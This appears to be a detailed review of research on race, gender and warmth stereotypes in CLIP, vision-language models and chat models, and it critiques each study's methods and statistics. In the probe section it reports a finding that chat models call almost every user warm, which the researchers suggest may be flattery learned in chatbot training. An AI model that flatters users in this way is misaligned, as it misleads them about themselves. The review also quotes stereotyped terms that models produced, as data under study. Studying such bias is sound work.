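Face A matches "friendly person" better than Face B does at first, but worse after the correction. Face B also matches "unfriendly person" better, so only the last row shows whether "friendly" or "unfriendly" fits each face better. Hausladen and colleagues reported positive and negative scores separately and did not subtract one from the other.

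Words with opposite meanings are close together in CLIP's text embeddings. The researchers found that positive words were not significantly closer to each other than to their negative counterparts. A face's score for "friendly" may therefore partly reflect how well the face matches any word about character. A warmth direction built only from positive words similarly mixes topic with tone.

### Why the researchers used synthetic faces

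In ordinary photographs, race may be correlated with other differences, such as how often people smile. Suppose smiling adds 0.010 to a face's warmth score and race adds nothing. If 70% of one group's photographs show a smile and 40% of another's do, the groups' average scores will differ by 0.003. A researcher who has only the race labels could mistake this difference for racial bias.

The synthetic faces came from an earlier project by Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan. They started with 100 random faces from an image generator and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three apparent races (Asian, Black and White). They then varied each version's age, smile, lighting and pose one at a time, which produced 30 images per version and 18,000 in total. Nine people rated each image to check that the edits had worked and that the person still looked the same.

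The six versions share a pose, an expression and a light source, so a consistent difference in their scores comes from the edit. This supports a causal claim, although the edit may change more than race. For example, Hausladen and colleagues found that the Asian images had the lightest backgrounds and the White images the darkest. They call these differences small and leave it to later research to test whether they affect the scores.

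The design also limited which combinations the researchers could study. The older faces, for example, all have the same expression, so the data can't show whether a smile has a different effect on an older woman than on a younger one.

Another approach is to edit real photographs. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues changed only the facial features, which keeps the background and clothing constant and preserves more of the detail of a real photograph.

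### Average differences by race

The study's published effect sizes pool all the trait dimensions, so there is none for warmth alone. They are measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. FairFace and UTKFace are collections of real photographs.

| Comparison | Synthetic faces | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian minus Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
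| Asian minus White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| White minus Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Men minus women | -0.11 | -0.08 | -0.36 |

The underlying similarities to positive traits averaged 0.2407 for Asian faces, 0.2355 for White faces and 0.2322 for Black faces. These differences are small, but they can matter when CLIP is used to choose between images. With the temperature τ at 0.01, the training formula for matching a caption with one of two images would turn the 0.0085 gap between Asian and Black faces into a probability of 70% for the Asian face and 30% for the Black face.

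Image search shows the same pattern. The researchers ranked the synthetic faces by how well they matched each trait and examined the top 1,000. Asian faces had an average skew score of 0.69, which means they appeared about twice as often as they would in an even split. Black faces appeared about 38% as often as expected.

Hausladen and colleagues interpret the high rankings of Asian faces as a favourable social perception. The evidence for that is weak because they calculated these figures without subtracting the scores for the neutral prompt, "a photo of a person". CLIP already matched Asian women best and Black men worst with that prompt, and the racial gaps may largely reflect that difference. The gaps do not isolate warmth, so they do not contradict the American stereotype of Asians as cold.

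### Smiles, lighting and pose

The researchers compared pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and measured how much the trait scores changed. Varying race, gender or age changed the scores about as much as varying expression, lighting or pose. Changing the smile had a larger effect than changing the age, and lighting had about the same effect as age. Replacing one person with another of the same race and gender had the largest effect.

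This comparison also pools all eight lists and ignores the direction of each change, so it can't show how many points of warmth a smile adds. The order depends on the size of the edits. Changing a frown to a broad grin might have a larger effect than some other edit, even if adding a slight smile would not.

The direction of change is more informative. The next table shows the correlations between positive and negative scores as the researchers varied each attribute.

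| Attribute varied | Positive and negative agency | Positive and negative communion |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | -.99 | -.54 |
| Lighting | .97 | .88 |
| Pose | .99 | .98 |

Changes in lighting and pose raised or lowered a face's match with "friendly" and "unfriendly" together. For instance, a face lit evenly from the front scored higher on every list than one lit from below. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting and pose affect how easily CLIP can read a face, which they call legibility, more than they affect its social judgement of the face.

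The researchers treat CLIP's response to smiling as a sign of human-like perception. Smiling separated positive from negative agency words, such as "powerful" and "powerless", but the correlation for communion, the dimension closest to warmth, was weaker and not statistically significant (p = .11).

### Race combined with gender

Differences between men and women partly explain the weak result for communion. A bigger smile lowered the match with negative communion words for men but raised it for Asian and Black women. For White women, the match first fell and then rose as the smile grew. The researchers had no human ratings of the same faces, so they could not say whether people would react this way.

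Black women's scores changed most with expression. When frowning, they had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight lists, including warmth and positive communion. Their scores on those two lists rose faster than any other group's as they smiled. At the broadest smiles, they mostly ranked third of the six groups on positive communion.

The faces of frowning Black women scored low on warmth, but they also matched negative communion words such as "threatening" and "dishonest" less than any other group's faces did. They matched words about character poorly in general, which looks more like CLIP picking up little about character from these faces than a stereotype of hostility. Both positive and negative communion scores rise when Black women smile, which also fits this explanation.

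Asian men had the highest scores for both negative communion and positive agency, which includes words such as "powerful", "wealthy" and "competitive". This combination resembles the envied stereotype of Asians in the American surveys, but gender accounts for some of it, since men of all three races scored higher than women on both lists. Also, the negative communion words are mostly about morality, while the American stereotype of Asians as cold is mainly about sociability.

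CLIP's warmth scores changed with age in opposite ways for Black and White women. Black women's scores were highest in youth, fell to their lowest in middle age and then rose again. White women's scores rose until middle age and then fell. An earlier study found that human raters saw White women as less warm as they moved into middle age, so CLIP's pattern for Black women resembles the human raters' pattern for White women.

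The age curves for Black women did not appear in the real photographs of FairFace or UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled lighting, pose and expression hid them. The image generator may instead age Black women's faces differently from real ageing, and editing real photographs would help to separate the two explanations. The average racial gaps in the real photographs are nearly as large as in the synthetic faces, so the researchers' statement that demographic biases are no longer apparent in real photographs holds only for the finer patterns.

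### Tests of other encoders

The experiment used only one version of CLIP, and later studies show that results can differ considerably between versions. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* covered 43 CLIP models. Only those trained on the largest dataset showed human-like impressions of trustworthiness, and CLIP models reflected an impression more strongly when people in a society widely shared it. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) tested 131 encoders for associations between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant concepts. Pleasantness is broader than warmth, but both studies suggest that training data is one source of the differences.

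In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 374 words on four CLIP models using FairFace photographs. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men, a group that the synthetic faces did not include. Reducing gender bias could increase racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that because the pictures show only faces, the associations must come from the model. But the photographs also differ in expression and lighting, and the synthetic faces show that both can change the scores.

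Changing the text encoder can alter the results even if the photographs stay the same. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared English CLIP with multilingual versions, testing communion with prompts such as "photo of a trustworthy person" and its opposite. With English prompts, their measure of racial skew in communion was 0.25 for English CLIP and 2.24, 2.74 and 4.49 for three multilingual models.

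The size of these increases is uncertain. Al Sahili and colleagues define skew as the relative difference between two groups' average similarities. A value of 4.49 would require one group's average to be several times another's, but the racial averages in the synthetic-face study differed by less than 4%. The figures may instead compare how often each group received the negative label. If so, and if the label was rare, a few portraits could produce a large ratio. Skew also has no direction, so it doesn't show which group CLIP matched with "untrustworthy".

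### What the scores imply for models that write

Some models that generate text about images contain part of CLIP. Hamidieh and colleagues note that LLaVA, for example, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. LLaVA can therefore inherit what the encoder represents about a face. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) identified units linked to race in the image encoders of CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.

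A warmth score depends on CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder. LLaVA uses a language model in place of that text encoder, and the language model may link the same face with different words. CLIP also scores only the phrases a researcher supplies, while a model that writes freely may describe a person's coat and never mention friendliness. Researchers can use CLIP's scores to choose which faces to test in such a model, but not to predict what it will write.

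There is better evidence that bias in CLIP's embeddings carries over to image search. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a link between bias in the embeddings and bias in search results, but acknowledged that this did not fully establish cause. Search uses the same similarities as the bias test, so a close link is less surprising there than for written descriptions.

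A model can also form an association in parts that developers add later. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) studied SteerViT, which adds layers to an existing image encoder so that a written prompt can direct it to part of a picture. They showed it four people who differed only in race. SteerViT selected the Black person 33 percentage points more often when the prompt was "the suspicious person" than when it was "the person".

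The model selected the Black person 9.2 points more often when given words about crime than when given words about occupations. Versions built on SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two newer image-text encoders, had smaller gaps of 4.5 and 4.3 points. Giving the crime prompt only to the last two of the six added layers reproduced 93% of the effect in the main version. The separate text encoder did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupation words, so testing that encoder alone would have missed the problem.

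Not every model that combines images and text shows this preference for crime words. It was absent in CLIPSeg, which uses CLIP to outline objects (-0.1 points), and almost absent in Qwen2.5-VL, which can write text (0.6 points).

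## Descriptions of people in images by eight models

Unlike CLIP, many vision-language models generate text descriptions of images, so researchers can test whether the descriptions change with the apparent race of the person shown. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on BASIC, a set of 18,360 generated images. In all eight, descriptions of Middle Eastern people scored higher for warmth than descriptions of Asian people. But the differences are small, and the scores sometimes conflict with the wording of the descriptions.

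### Friendliness ratings for matched images

A year earlier, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) had also looked for warmth in models' responses to matched images, in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. They used 171,000 generated images of people at work, grouped in sets that show the same scene with a different person each time. In the part of the collection that varies race and gender, each set has 12 images, one each of a man and a woman from six racial groups. Five open models wrote more than 57 million responses to the full collection.

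The researchers counted words for warmth and competence with the dictionaries by Nicolas and colleagues, but published only the competence counts because the images show people doing their jobs. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024), a shorter paper on the same images, they found that White men received the most competence words in 29% of the sets, although they made up only 8% of the images.

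Their evidence on warmth comes from direct ratings. They told the model that, according to a new study, "you can predict how friendly someone is just by looking at them", then asked it to rate a new employee from 1 (cold and anti-social) to 10 (warm and friendly). This scale measures sociability but not morality. The table shows the average ratings from four of the models, first for men and then for women.

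| Group | BakLLaVA | InstructBLIP 7B | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.33 / 8.04 | 8.01 / 8.08 | 7.73 / 7.91 | 7.91 / 7.97 |
| Latino | 8.08 / 7.62 | 8.03 / 8.12 | 7.76 / 7.89 | 7.88 / 7.96 |
| Middle Eastern | 8.27 / 7.36 | 8.04 / 8.13 | 7.60 / 7.68 | 7.85 / 7.94 |
| Indian | 7.63 / 7.37 | 8.09 / 8.21 | 7.57 / 7.66 | 7.89 / 7.95 |
| Asian | 7.28 / 7.21 | 8.01 / 8.12 | 7.55 / 7.77 | 7.86 / 7.94 |
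| White | 6.81 / 7.10 | 8.04 / 8.12 | 7.67 / 7.83 | 7.84 / 7.95 |

Only BakLLaVA rated the groups very differently. It rated Black men 1.5 points friendlier than White men. In the other three models, the gap between the highest and lowest group of the same gender never exceeded a quarter of a point. Body weight had a far larger effect than race in BakLLaVA, which gave obese men an average rating of 3.21 and thin men 7.44.

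### The BASIC images

Choi and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of race and gender from those of colour, which earlier collections of matched images had not controlled for. They asked GPT-4 for actions that suit each of 181 occupations and kept five per occupation. For each action, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew an Asian man in white clothes against a grey background. They then had it edit this seed image to show a man and a woman from each of six groups (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White), and edit each result again to make the clothes blue or red.

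Each occupation has 180 images, one for each combination of five actions, two genders, six groups and three colours. The researchers removed images that CLIP scored as poor matches for their prompts and images that a safety filter flagged. They dropped an occupation entirely if any of its images failed, which left 102 occupations.

Each model received an image with the prompt "Describe this person objectively." The researchers chose this wording because it suggests no situation and offers no choice of answers. It probably also discourages guesses about character, which would make warmth stereotypes harder to find in the descriptions. The researchers scored each description by projecting its embedding onto separate warmth and competence directions.

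They then compared the scores in pairs. An image of an Asian woman in blue repairing an engine, for example, has a counterpart that shows a Middle Eastern woman in blue doing the same. For every such pair, the researchers subtracted one warmth score from the other, and they used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. The test calculates:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

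Each comparison between two racial groups has 3,060 pairs, one for each combination of 102 occupations, five actions, two genders and three colours. The difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96.

### Warmth by group

The published t-values also show which group in each pair had the higher average, so they give a full order for each model.

| Model | Groups from highest to lowest warmth score |
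|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Black, Indian, Middle Eastern, Latino, White, Asian |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Indian, Middle Eastern, Black, Latino, Asian, White |
| InstructBLIP 7B | Black, Middle Eastern, Latino, Indian, White, Asian |
| InstructBLIP 13B | Black, Middle Eastern, Latino, Indian, White, Asian |
| Pixtral 12B | Middle Eastern, Black, Latino, White, Asian, Indian |
| Pixtral Large | Middle Eastern, Black, Latino, Asian, White, Indian |
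| Qwen 2.5 7B | Middle Eastern, Asian, Black, Latino, Indian, White |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Middle Eastern, Black, Latino, Asian, White, Indian |

Middle Eastern people scored significantly higher than Asian people in all eight models and significantly higher than White people in seven. Black people also scored higher than White people in every model, significantly so in seven. Groups next to each other in the table often don't differ reliably.

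Choi and colleagues conclude that in most models, Asian and White people had the lowest warmth scores and Black and Middle Eastern people the highest. However, Asian and White people had the lowest scores only in the Llama and InstructBLIP models. Indian people scored lowest in both Pixtral models and the larger Qwen model, but highest in the larger Llama model. White people scored higher than Asian people in four models and lower in the other four.

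The published warmth result for Pixtral Large that puts Indian people far above Latino people (t = 9.23) must be wrong, because the same results put Latino people level with Asian people and Asian people above Indian people. It is probably a copying error, since the same number appears in the competence results for that model's comparison of Asian and Indian people. The table above does not use it.

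These rankings differ from those in surveys of people. German respondents gave immigrants from Arabic countries the lowest warmth score of 18 groups, and American students placed White people in a warmer cluster than Asian people. The low scores for Asian people in the Llama 11B and InstructBLIP models resemble the American stereotype, but Asian people ranked second in Qwen 7B.

Groups with higher warmth scores usually had lower competence scores. This was true in 86 of the 119 comparisons between racial groups across the models, excluding the faulty figure. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring formula, which can create such a trade-off by itself. Asian people scored significantly higher than Middle Eastern people on competence in all eight models.

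### How large the differences are

With thousands of pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose the average difference between two groups is 0.005 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.05. The same difference gives a t of 5.5 with 3,060 pairs, which is highly significant, but a t of 1.0 with 100 pairs, which is not significant.

Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs (about 55 for 3,060 pairs) removes the effect of sample size. The result is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and it equals 0.1 in both versions of the example.

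By this measure, descriptions of Middle Eastern people scored higher than those of Asian people by between 0.04 (Qwen 7B) and 0.14 (InstructBLIP 7B). All of these differences are below the usual threshold for a small effect (0.2). If the differences follow a bell curve, the description of the Middle Eastern person scored higher in 52% to 56% of pairs, so someone who read a few dozen pairs would be unlikely to notice the difference.

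The differences are still too many to be due to chance. Across the eight models, 78 of the 120 racial comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about six would be expected if there were no real differences.

The tests overstate the certainty of any single result. The 3,060 pairs come from 510 scenes, each shown in six versions that differ in gender and colour. If a scene's pastry tray or stethoscope affects how a model describes two people, it may do so in all six versions. In the extreme case, where all six gave the same difference, each t-value would shrink by a factor of about 2.4. Middle Eastern people would then score significantly higher than Asian people in three models instead of eight. The true figure lies in between, and an analysis that treated each scene as one unit could find it.

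### Larger and smaller models

Choi and colleagues compared models by counting significant results over 19 tests, of which 15 were about race, three about colour and one about gender. The table below covers only the racial tests. The last two columns are based on t-values converted as described above. They ignore the direction of each difference and omit the faulty figure for Pixtral Large.

| Model | Significant racial differences, out of 15 | Average size | Largest |
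|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 11 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 8 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Pixtral 12B | 12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The larger model had more significant differences than the smaller one in the Llama and Qwen families but fewer in the InstructBLIP and Pixtral families, so larger models did not consistently stereotype more or less.

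The counts are a poor measure of how much the differences changed, because they record only whether each difference passed the threshold. A difference of 0.16 and one of 0.04 count the same. Pixtral's count fell only from 12 to 11, but its average difference shrank by more than a third, almost as much as InstructBLIP's.

Even the standardised differences are an imperfect way to compare models, because they depend on how much a model's descriptions vary between images as well as on the gap between groups. If a large model describes similar scenes in more uniform language than a small one, its standardised differences will be larger even if it favours no group more than the small model does. The average warmth scores would show whether this happens, but the published results include only test statistics.

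The models also differ in how they process images. Llama 3.2 passes image information to extra layers inside the language model, whereas the other three families feed it in alongside the words of the prompt. Choi and colleagues found no clear link between the way a model processes images and the number of significant differences. They compared only four families, which also differ in training data and safety training, so the study could hardly have isolated the effect of image processing.

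Models from the same family seem to rank the groups similarly. The Spearman correlation between the two model sizes in a family averages .87, compared with .52 for models from different families. These figures are rough because there are only six groups, and there are exceptions. Pixtral Large, from a French company, and Qwen 72B, from a Chinese one, rank the six groups in exactly the same order.

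### The words that set groups apart

A score doesn't show which words produced it. To find words typical of each group, Choi and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word appears in descriptions of one group with how often it appears in all descriptions:

PMI = log₂ (frequency in the group's descriptions / frequency in all descriptions)

If "welcoming" makes up 4 of every 10,000 words overall and 8 of every 10,000 words about Latino people, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. The PMI would be 0 if the word were as common for Latino people as overall, and -1 if it were half as common. With six groups of equal size, the maximum PMI is about 2.6, for a word that a model uses for only one group.

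The researchers kept only words whose embeddings lay close to the warmth direction, then listed the 20 with the highest PMI for each group and model. The table gives examples for four of the groups. At least one model used each of these words more often when describing that group than it did overall.

| Group | Words about character or manner | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | respectful, gentle, thoughtful, kind | beauty, secured, slicked, fluffy, tasting |
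| Latino | welcoming, friendly, thoughtfulness, pleasant, cheerful | slicked, delicious, fluffy, grayish, hot |
| Middle Eastern | respectful, trustworthiness, gentle, welcoming, friendly | attractive, stylish, secured, tasting, prayerful |
| White | cheerful, gratitude, welcoming, friendly, lively | tasting, rugged, heated, hot, fluffy |

The words in the right-hand column passed the warmth filter although they concern food, temperature, clothes or looks. "Slicked", which presumably describes hair, has the highest PMI of any warmth word for Latino people in both Llama models. The smaller model used it about 3.5 times as often for Latino people as it did overall.

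The left-hand column is much the same for every group. "Friendly" and "welcoming" appear for three of the four groups, so the lists don't show that models use kind words for only one group. The lists are mostly compliments and neutral terms, which suggests that groups with lower scores receive fewer or different compliments rather than insults.

Choi and colleagues name "friendly" as a word typical of Middle Eastern people and treat it as support for that group's high scores. But in several models the word was more typical of White people, who scored lower. The table shows the PMI of "friendly" in four models that list it for both groups.

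| Model | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.354 | 0.405 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.024 | 0.325 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | -0.029 | 0.458 |

Qwen 72B used "friendly" about 40% more often for White people than for Middle Eastern people, yet Middle Eastern people had the highest warmth score in that model and White people the second lowest. The model did use "welcoming" and "gentle" more often for Middle Eastern people. The warmth score is a projection that reflects all the words in a description, including those unrelated to character, so it can differ from what the use of "friendly" alone would suggest.

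PMI also exaggerates the associations of rare words. If a word appears four times in all the descriptions and two of those happen to be about White people, its PMI is about 1.6. Choi and colleagues don't mention a minimum number of uses. Some unrelated words have identical scores, as one would expect if each appeared only a few times. For example, "committed" and "freshness" both score 0.612 for White people in Llama 11B.

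Howard and colleagues used a stricter version, comparing each group with all the others and keeping only words that were more than twice as frequent for that group and appeared at least ten times. They then asked GPT-4 to pick out words that might be stereotypical or offensive. In a sample checked by three people, the majority also marked 82% of the words GPT-4 picked, but GPT-4 picked only 29% of the words the majority marked.

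Their lists contain the cold words scarce in BASIC. BakLLaVA's lists include "suspicious" and "arrogant" for Middle Eastern men, "narcissistic" and "smug" for White men, and "quiet" and "reserved" for young Asian people, which fits the stereotype of Asian Americans as aloof. InstructBLIP's list for Latino women includes "manipulative", and LLaVA-Gemma's list for Black women includes "angry".

The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with BASIC. Howard and colleagues asked the models to invent a backstory for the person or list personality traits, so the models had to make something up. The filter also selected for offensive words, and ten uses is very few among millions of responses. The lists therefore show what these models sometimes write about a group, but most of their descriptions were neutral.

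### Warmth and sentiment

Most earlier studies of stereotypes in image descriptions measured sentiment. Choi and colleagues argue that this misses stereotypes because developers train models to sound positive about everyone. To compare sentiment with their own measure, they also scored the descriptions with VADER, a sentiment program that uses a word list and rules designed for social media.

Warmth and sentiment were weakly correlated (.189), sharing less than 4% of their variation. Competence and sentiment were almost unrelated (.014), and VADER showed fewer significant differences between groups.

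These figures don't show which measure is right. Llama 90B's descriptions were most positive for White people and least positive for Indian people, but its warmth scores were highest for Indian people and lowest for White people. The model also used the word "cheerful" 4.4 times as often for White people as it did overall.

A description can be positive without implying warmth, for instance by calling someone brilliant. That explanation fits "cheerful" less well, because the word describes how a person comes across to others. People could check the scores directly by reading a sample of the descriptions and judging how warm each person seems. Without such a check, there is little reason to trust the warmth scores over the sentiment scores where they conflict.

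### Men, women and the colour of clothes

People generally see women as warmer than men and often as less competent, as in the Korean comments that Kim and Johnson analysed. BASIC finds the opposite for warmth in six of the eight models, with men scoring significantly higher. The standardised difference in those six ranges from 0.13 to 0.37, and in each of them it is larger than the largest difference between racial groups. Women scored as warmer only in Qwen 7B, and Qwen 72B showed no reliable difference.

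Women also scored higher than men on competence in seven models. Choi and colleagues list "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" as typical words for women on that dimension, and these mostly concern appearance. If the competence direction responds to such words, descriptions that focus on a woman's looks will raise her competence score, and the formula may then lower her warmth score. The reversed stereotype could therefore come from descriptions of women's appearance rather than from an association between women and coldness.

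InstructBLIP 7B appears in both this study and the earlier one, so its results can be compared. When Howard and colleagues asked it to rate friendliness, it gave women slightly higher ratings than men in all six racial groups, but in BASIC its descriptions of men scored as clearly warmer. Black people had the highest warmth score of the six groups in BASIC but the lowest average friendliness rating, although the ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point. The images and prompts also differed, so the comparison can't show which measure is wrong, but the two evidently don't measure the same thing.

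In all eight models, people in blue or white scored as significantly warmer than people in red. The difference between blue and red averaged about 0.12 standard deviations, roughly twice the average difference between racial groups and about as large as the largest.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate blue with calm and red with aggression. But the red and blue images may also differ from the white ones in expression or posture. The generator's editing strength runs from 0, which leaves an image unchanged, to 1, which redraws it completely, and the researchers used 0.8 to change colour, compared with 0.7 to change race and gender. The blue images were also darker on average. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that clothing could affect the findings of studies that use ordinary photographs, where people seldom dress the same.

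### Other explanations for the racial differences

The images of Asian men in white are the originals, and the generator made all the others by editing them. The edited faces may retain traces of the originals, which would make the groups look more alike and shrink any differences between them.

Editing the images could also create differences between groups. The researchers told the generator not to change the pose or background, but they didn't tell it to keep the facial expression the same. If it gave Middle Eastern faces broader smiles, a model could describe the smiles accurately and raise that group's warmth score without stereotyping anyone. The study that tested CLIP on synthetic faces avoided this problem by varying smiles separately from race. In BASIC, researchers could control for smiling by having people rate how much each person smiles and comparing only images with similar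 ratings. The published checks didn't include human ratings of expression or of whether each person looked like a member of the intended group.

A model asked to describe someone objectively may also name the person's ethnic group, as in "a Middle Eastern man", or mention a headscarf. If the embedding model places "Middle Eastern" closer than "Asian" to words like "friendly" and "sincere", the description of the Middle Eastern person will score higher for warmth even if the rest of the text is identical.

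Choi and colleagues used the same embedding method to score all eight models, so such an association would tend to shift all the scores in the same direction. That could explain why Middle Eastern people ranked above Asian people, and blue above red, in every model. It explains the results for Indian people less well, since they ranked first in one model and last in three, though models may also differ in how often they name a group. Replacing every mention of race and colour with a neutral word and rescoring the descriptions would show how much of the effect remains.

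## Finding and changing warmth judgements inside a model

Ratings and descriptions show only what a model writes. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and change them to see whether the output changes. This could show whether a model distinguishes warm people from cold ones even when its answers are uniformly polite.

### Linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the warmth of a message, from those activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and turns the total into a probability:

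probability of "warm" = 1 / (1 + exp(-total))

Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose a layer had only three, 0.5, -1.0 and 2.0, and the probe had learned the weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 and an offset of -0.2. The total would be 0.6 - 0.4 + 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.65, so the probe would label the message warm. The weights define a direction, like the warmth directions computed from word lists, but the probe learns them from labelled examples.

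### Warmth in users' messages

In *Artificial Impressions*, Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown used probes to study how models represent the people who write to them. They tested the chatbot versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

To get labelled examples, they asked each model to write a message from a user with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits from the Nicolas dictionary, alone and in pairs, which produced 274,830 messages per model. They then fed each model its own messages, recorded the activations at every layer, and trained separate probes to predict whether the original traits were warm or cold and competent or incompetent.

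Before training the probes, they asked the models for their impression of each message's writer. In one version of the question the writer was "me", the user in the conversation, and in the other it was "the author" of a text. The table shows the answers for warmth. About half the messages were based on warm traits.

| Model | Correct, "me" | Correct, "the author" | Called warm, "me" | Called warm, "the author" |
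|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 62% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 81% | 96% | 53% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 74% | 99% | 68% |

When speaking to users directly, the models called almost all of them warm, so their answers were no better than chance. They were more accurate about a third person. Deas and McKeown suggest that chatbot training may cause this flattery, but the results for only one of the three base models support this. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B called 48% of users warm, while the other two base models did so at least 97% of the time.

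The best probes for warmth were right 80–90% of the time, and the best for competence 75–85%. Accuracy peaked at or before the middle layers. The comparison with direct questions favours the probes because they were trained on many thousands of labelled examples, while the models answered without any. Llama 3.1 8B's 81% for a third person is already close to the probes' range.

Part of the probes' success comes from obvious wording. A classifier that only counted words did much better on warmth than on competence, though the probes beat it at most layers. Warm messages contained polite phrases such as "I was wondering if you could", while cold ones had more negations and more uses of "you". The labels still match human judgement fairly well. When four annotators compared pairs of messages, their choices agreed with the intended warmth at a Cohen's kappa of .75, where 1 is perfect agreement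 and 0 is chance-level agreement.

### Dialect as an ethnic cue

The study's only ethnic cue was dialect. Deas and McKeown ran the probes on 200 tweets in African American Language, their term for AAVE, and 200 in White Mainstream English. In Llama 3.1 8B, tweets that more strongly resembled African American Language scored lower on warmth (a correlation of -.32) and especially on competence (-.52).

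Those tweets also differed in topic and tone, so the researchers repeated the test on texts with the same content in both varieties. The African American Language versions again scored lower, with a t-value of -24.8 for competence but only -3.9 for warmth. The test combined five versions of each probe. If it counted each pair of texts five times and the five versions gave nearly the same scores, the corrected t-values would be about -11 and -1.7, and the warmth difference would not be significant.

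The larger gap for competence fits Törnberg's results, but the training messages may explain some of it. When a model had to write as an incompetent user, it often used informal spellings and words such as "gonna", some of which are also common in African American Language. A probe trained on these messages will give the dialect lower competence scores because of these shared features. This effect is partly the stereotype itself, because the model used those features to represent incompetence. The low warmth scores are harder to interpret, since tweets from both groups scored low. The probe had learned to recognise polite requests to a chatbot as warm, and people seldom write tweets in that form.

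### Turning comparisons into a scale

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, studied warmth judgements about groups instead of individual writers. They took 98 social groups, covering race, gender, occupation and ideology, from the lists behind StereoMap and earlier surveys. They asked a model to choose the warmer of two groups or, in separate questions, the more competent one. They presented the groups in both orders and repeated each comparison ten times.

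They converted the choices into scores with a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group has a fixed score plus some random noise, so that a judge sometimes prefers the lower-scoring group. For groups A and B, the formula is:

probability of choosing A = Φ[(score of A - score of B) / √(noise of A² + noise of B²)]

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose A has a warmth score of 1.1 and B has 0.5, with noise levels of 0.6 and 0.8. The value in brackets is then (1.1 − 0.5) / √(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.6. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose A in about 73% of comparisons. If B's score were −0.9, the gap would be 2 and the model should choose A about 98% of the time. In practice, the researchers search for the scores and noise levels that best fit the observed choices.

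The method estimates the distance between groups, whereas the study of Chinese regions only counted wins. If the model sometimes picks one of two groups and sometimes the other, the two get similar scores. But if a tiny preference leads the model to pick the same group every time, the formula still puts them far apart.

The scores also don't measure how strongly a model stereotypes. Their scale is arbitrary, because doubling every score and every noise level leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and Wu and colleagues set the standard deviation to 1 in every model. This rescaling guarantees the wider spread that they present as an advantage over StereoMap's direct ratings, whose standard deviation was 0.71. A better argument for the comparisons is that they separated groups that the direct ratings didn't, since over a third of the groups had exactly the same warmth score in the direct ratings.

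### Differences between models and sizes

The researchers tested the scores on pairs they had held back, checking whether the model usually chose the group with the higher score. The table shows the accuracy for warmth, with and without a prompt that told the model to reason first.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 74.7% | 89.5% |
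| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 94.5% |

In all three model families, the larger model was more predictable with either prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B was more predictable than DeepSeek 67B, so size was not the only factor. Accuracy was usually lower for warmth than for competence. High accuracy shows only that a model's choices fit a single ranking of the groups, not that the model is more prejudiced or that its ranking matches people's.

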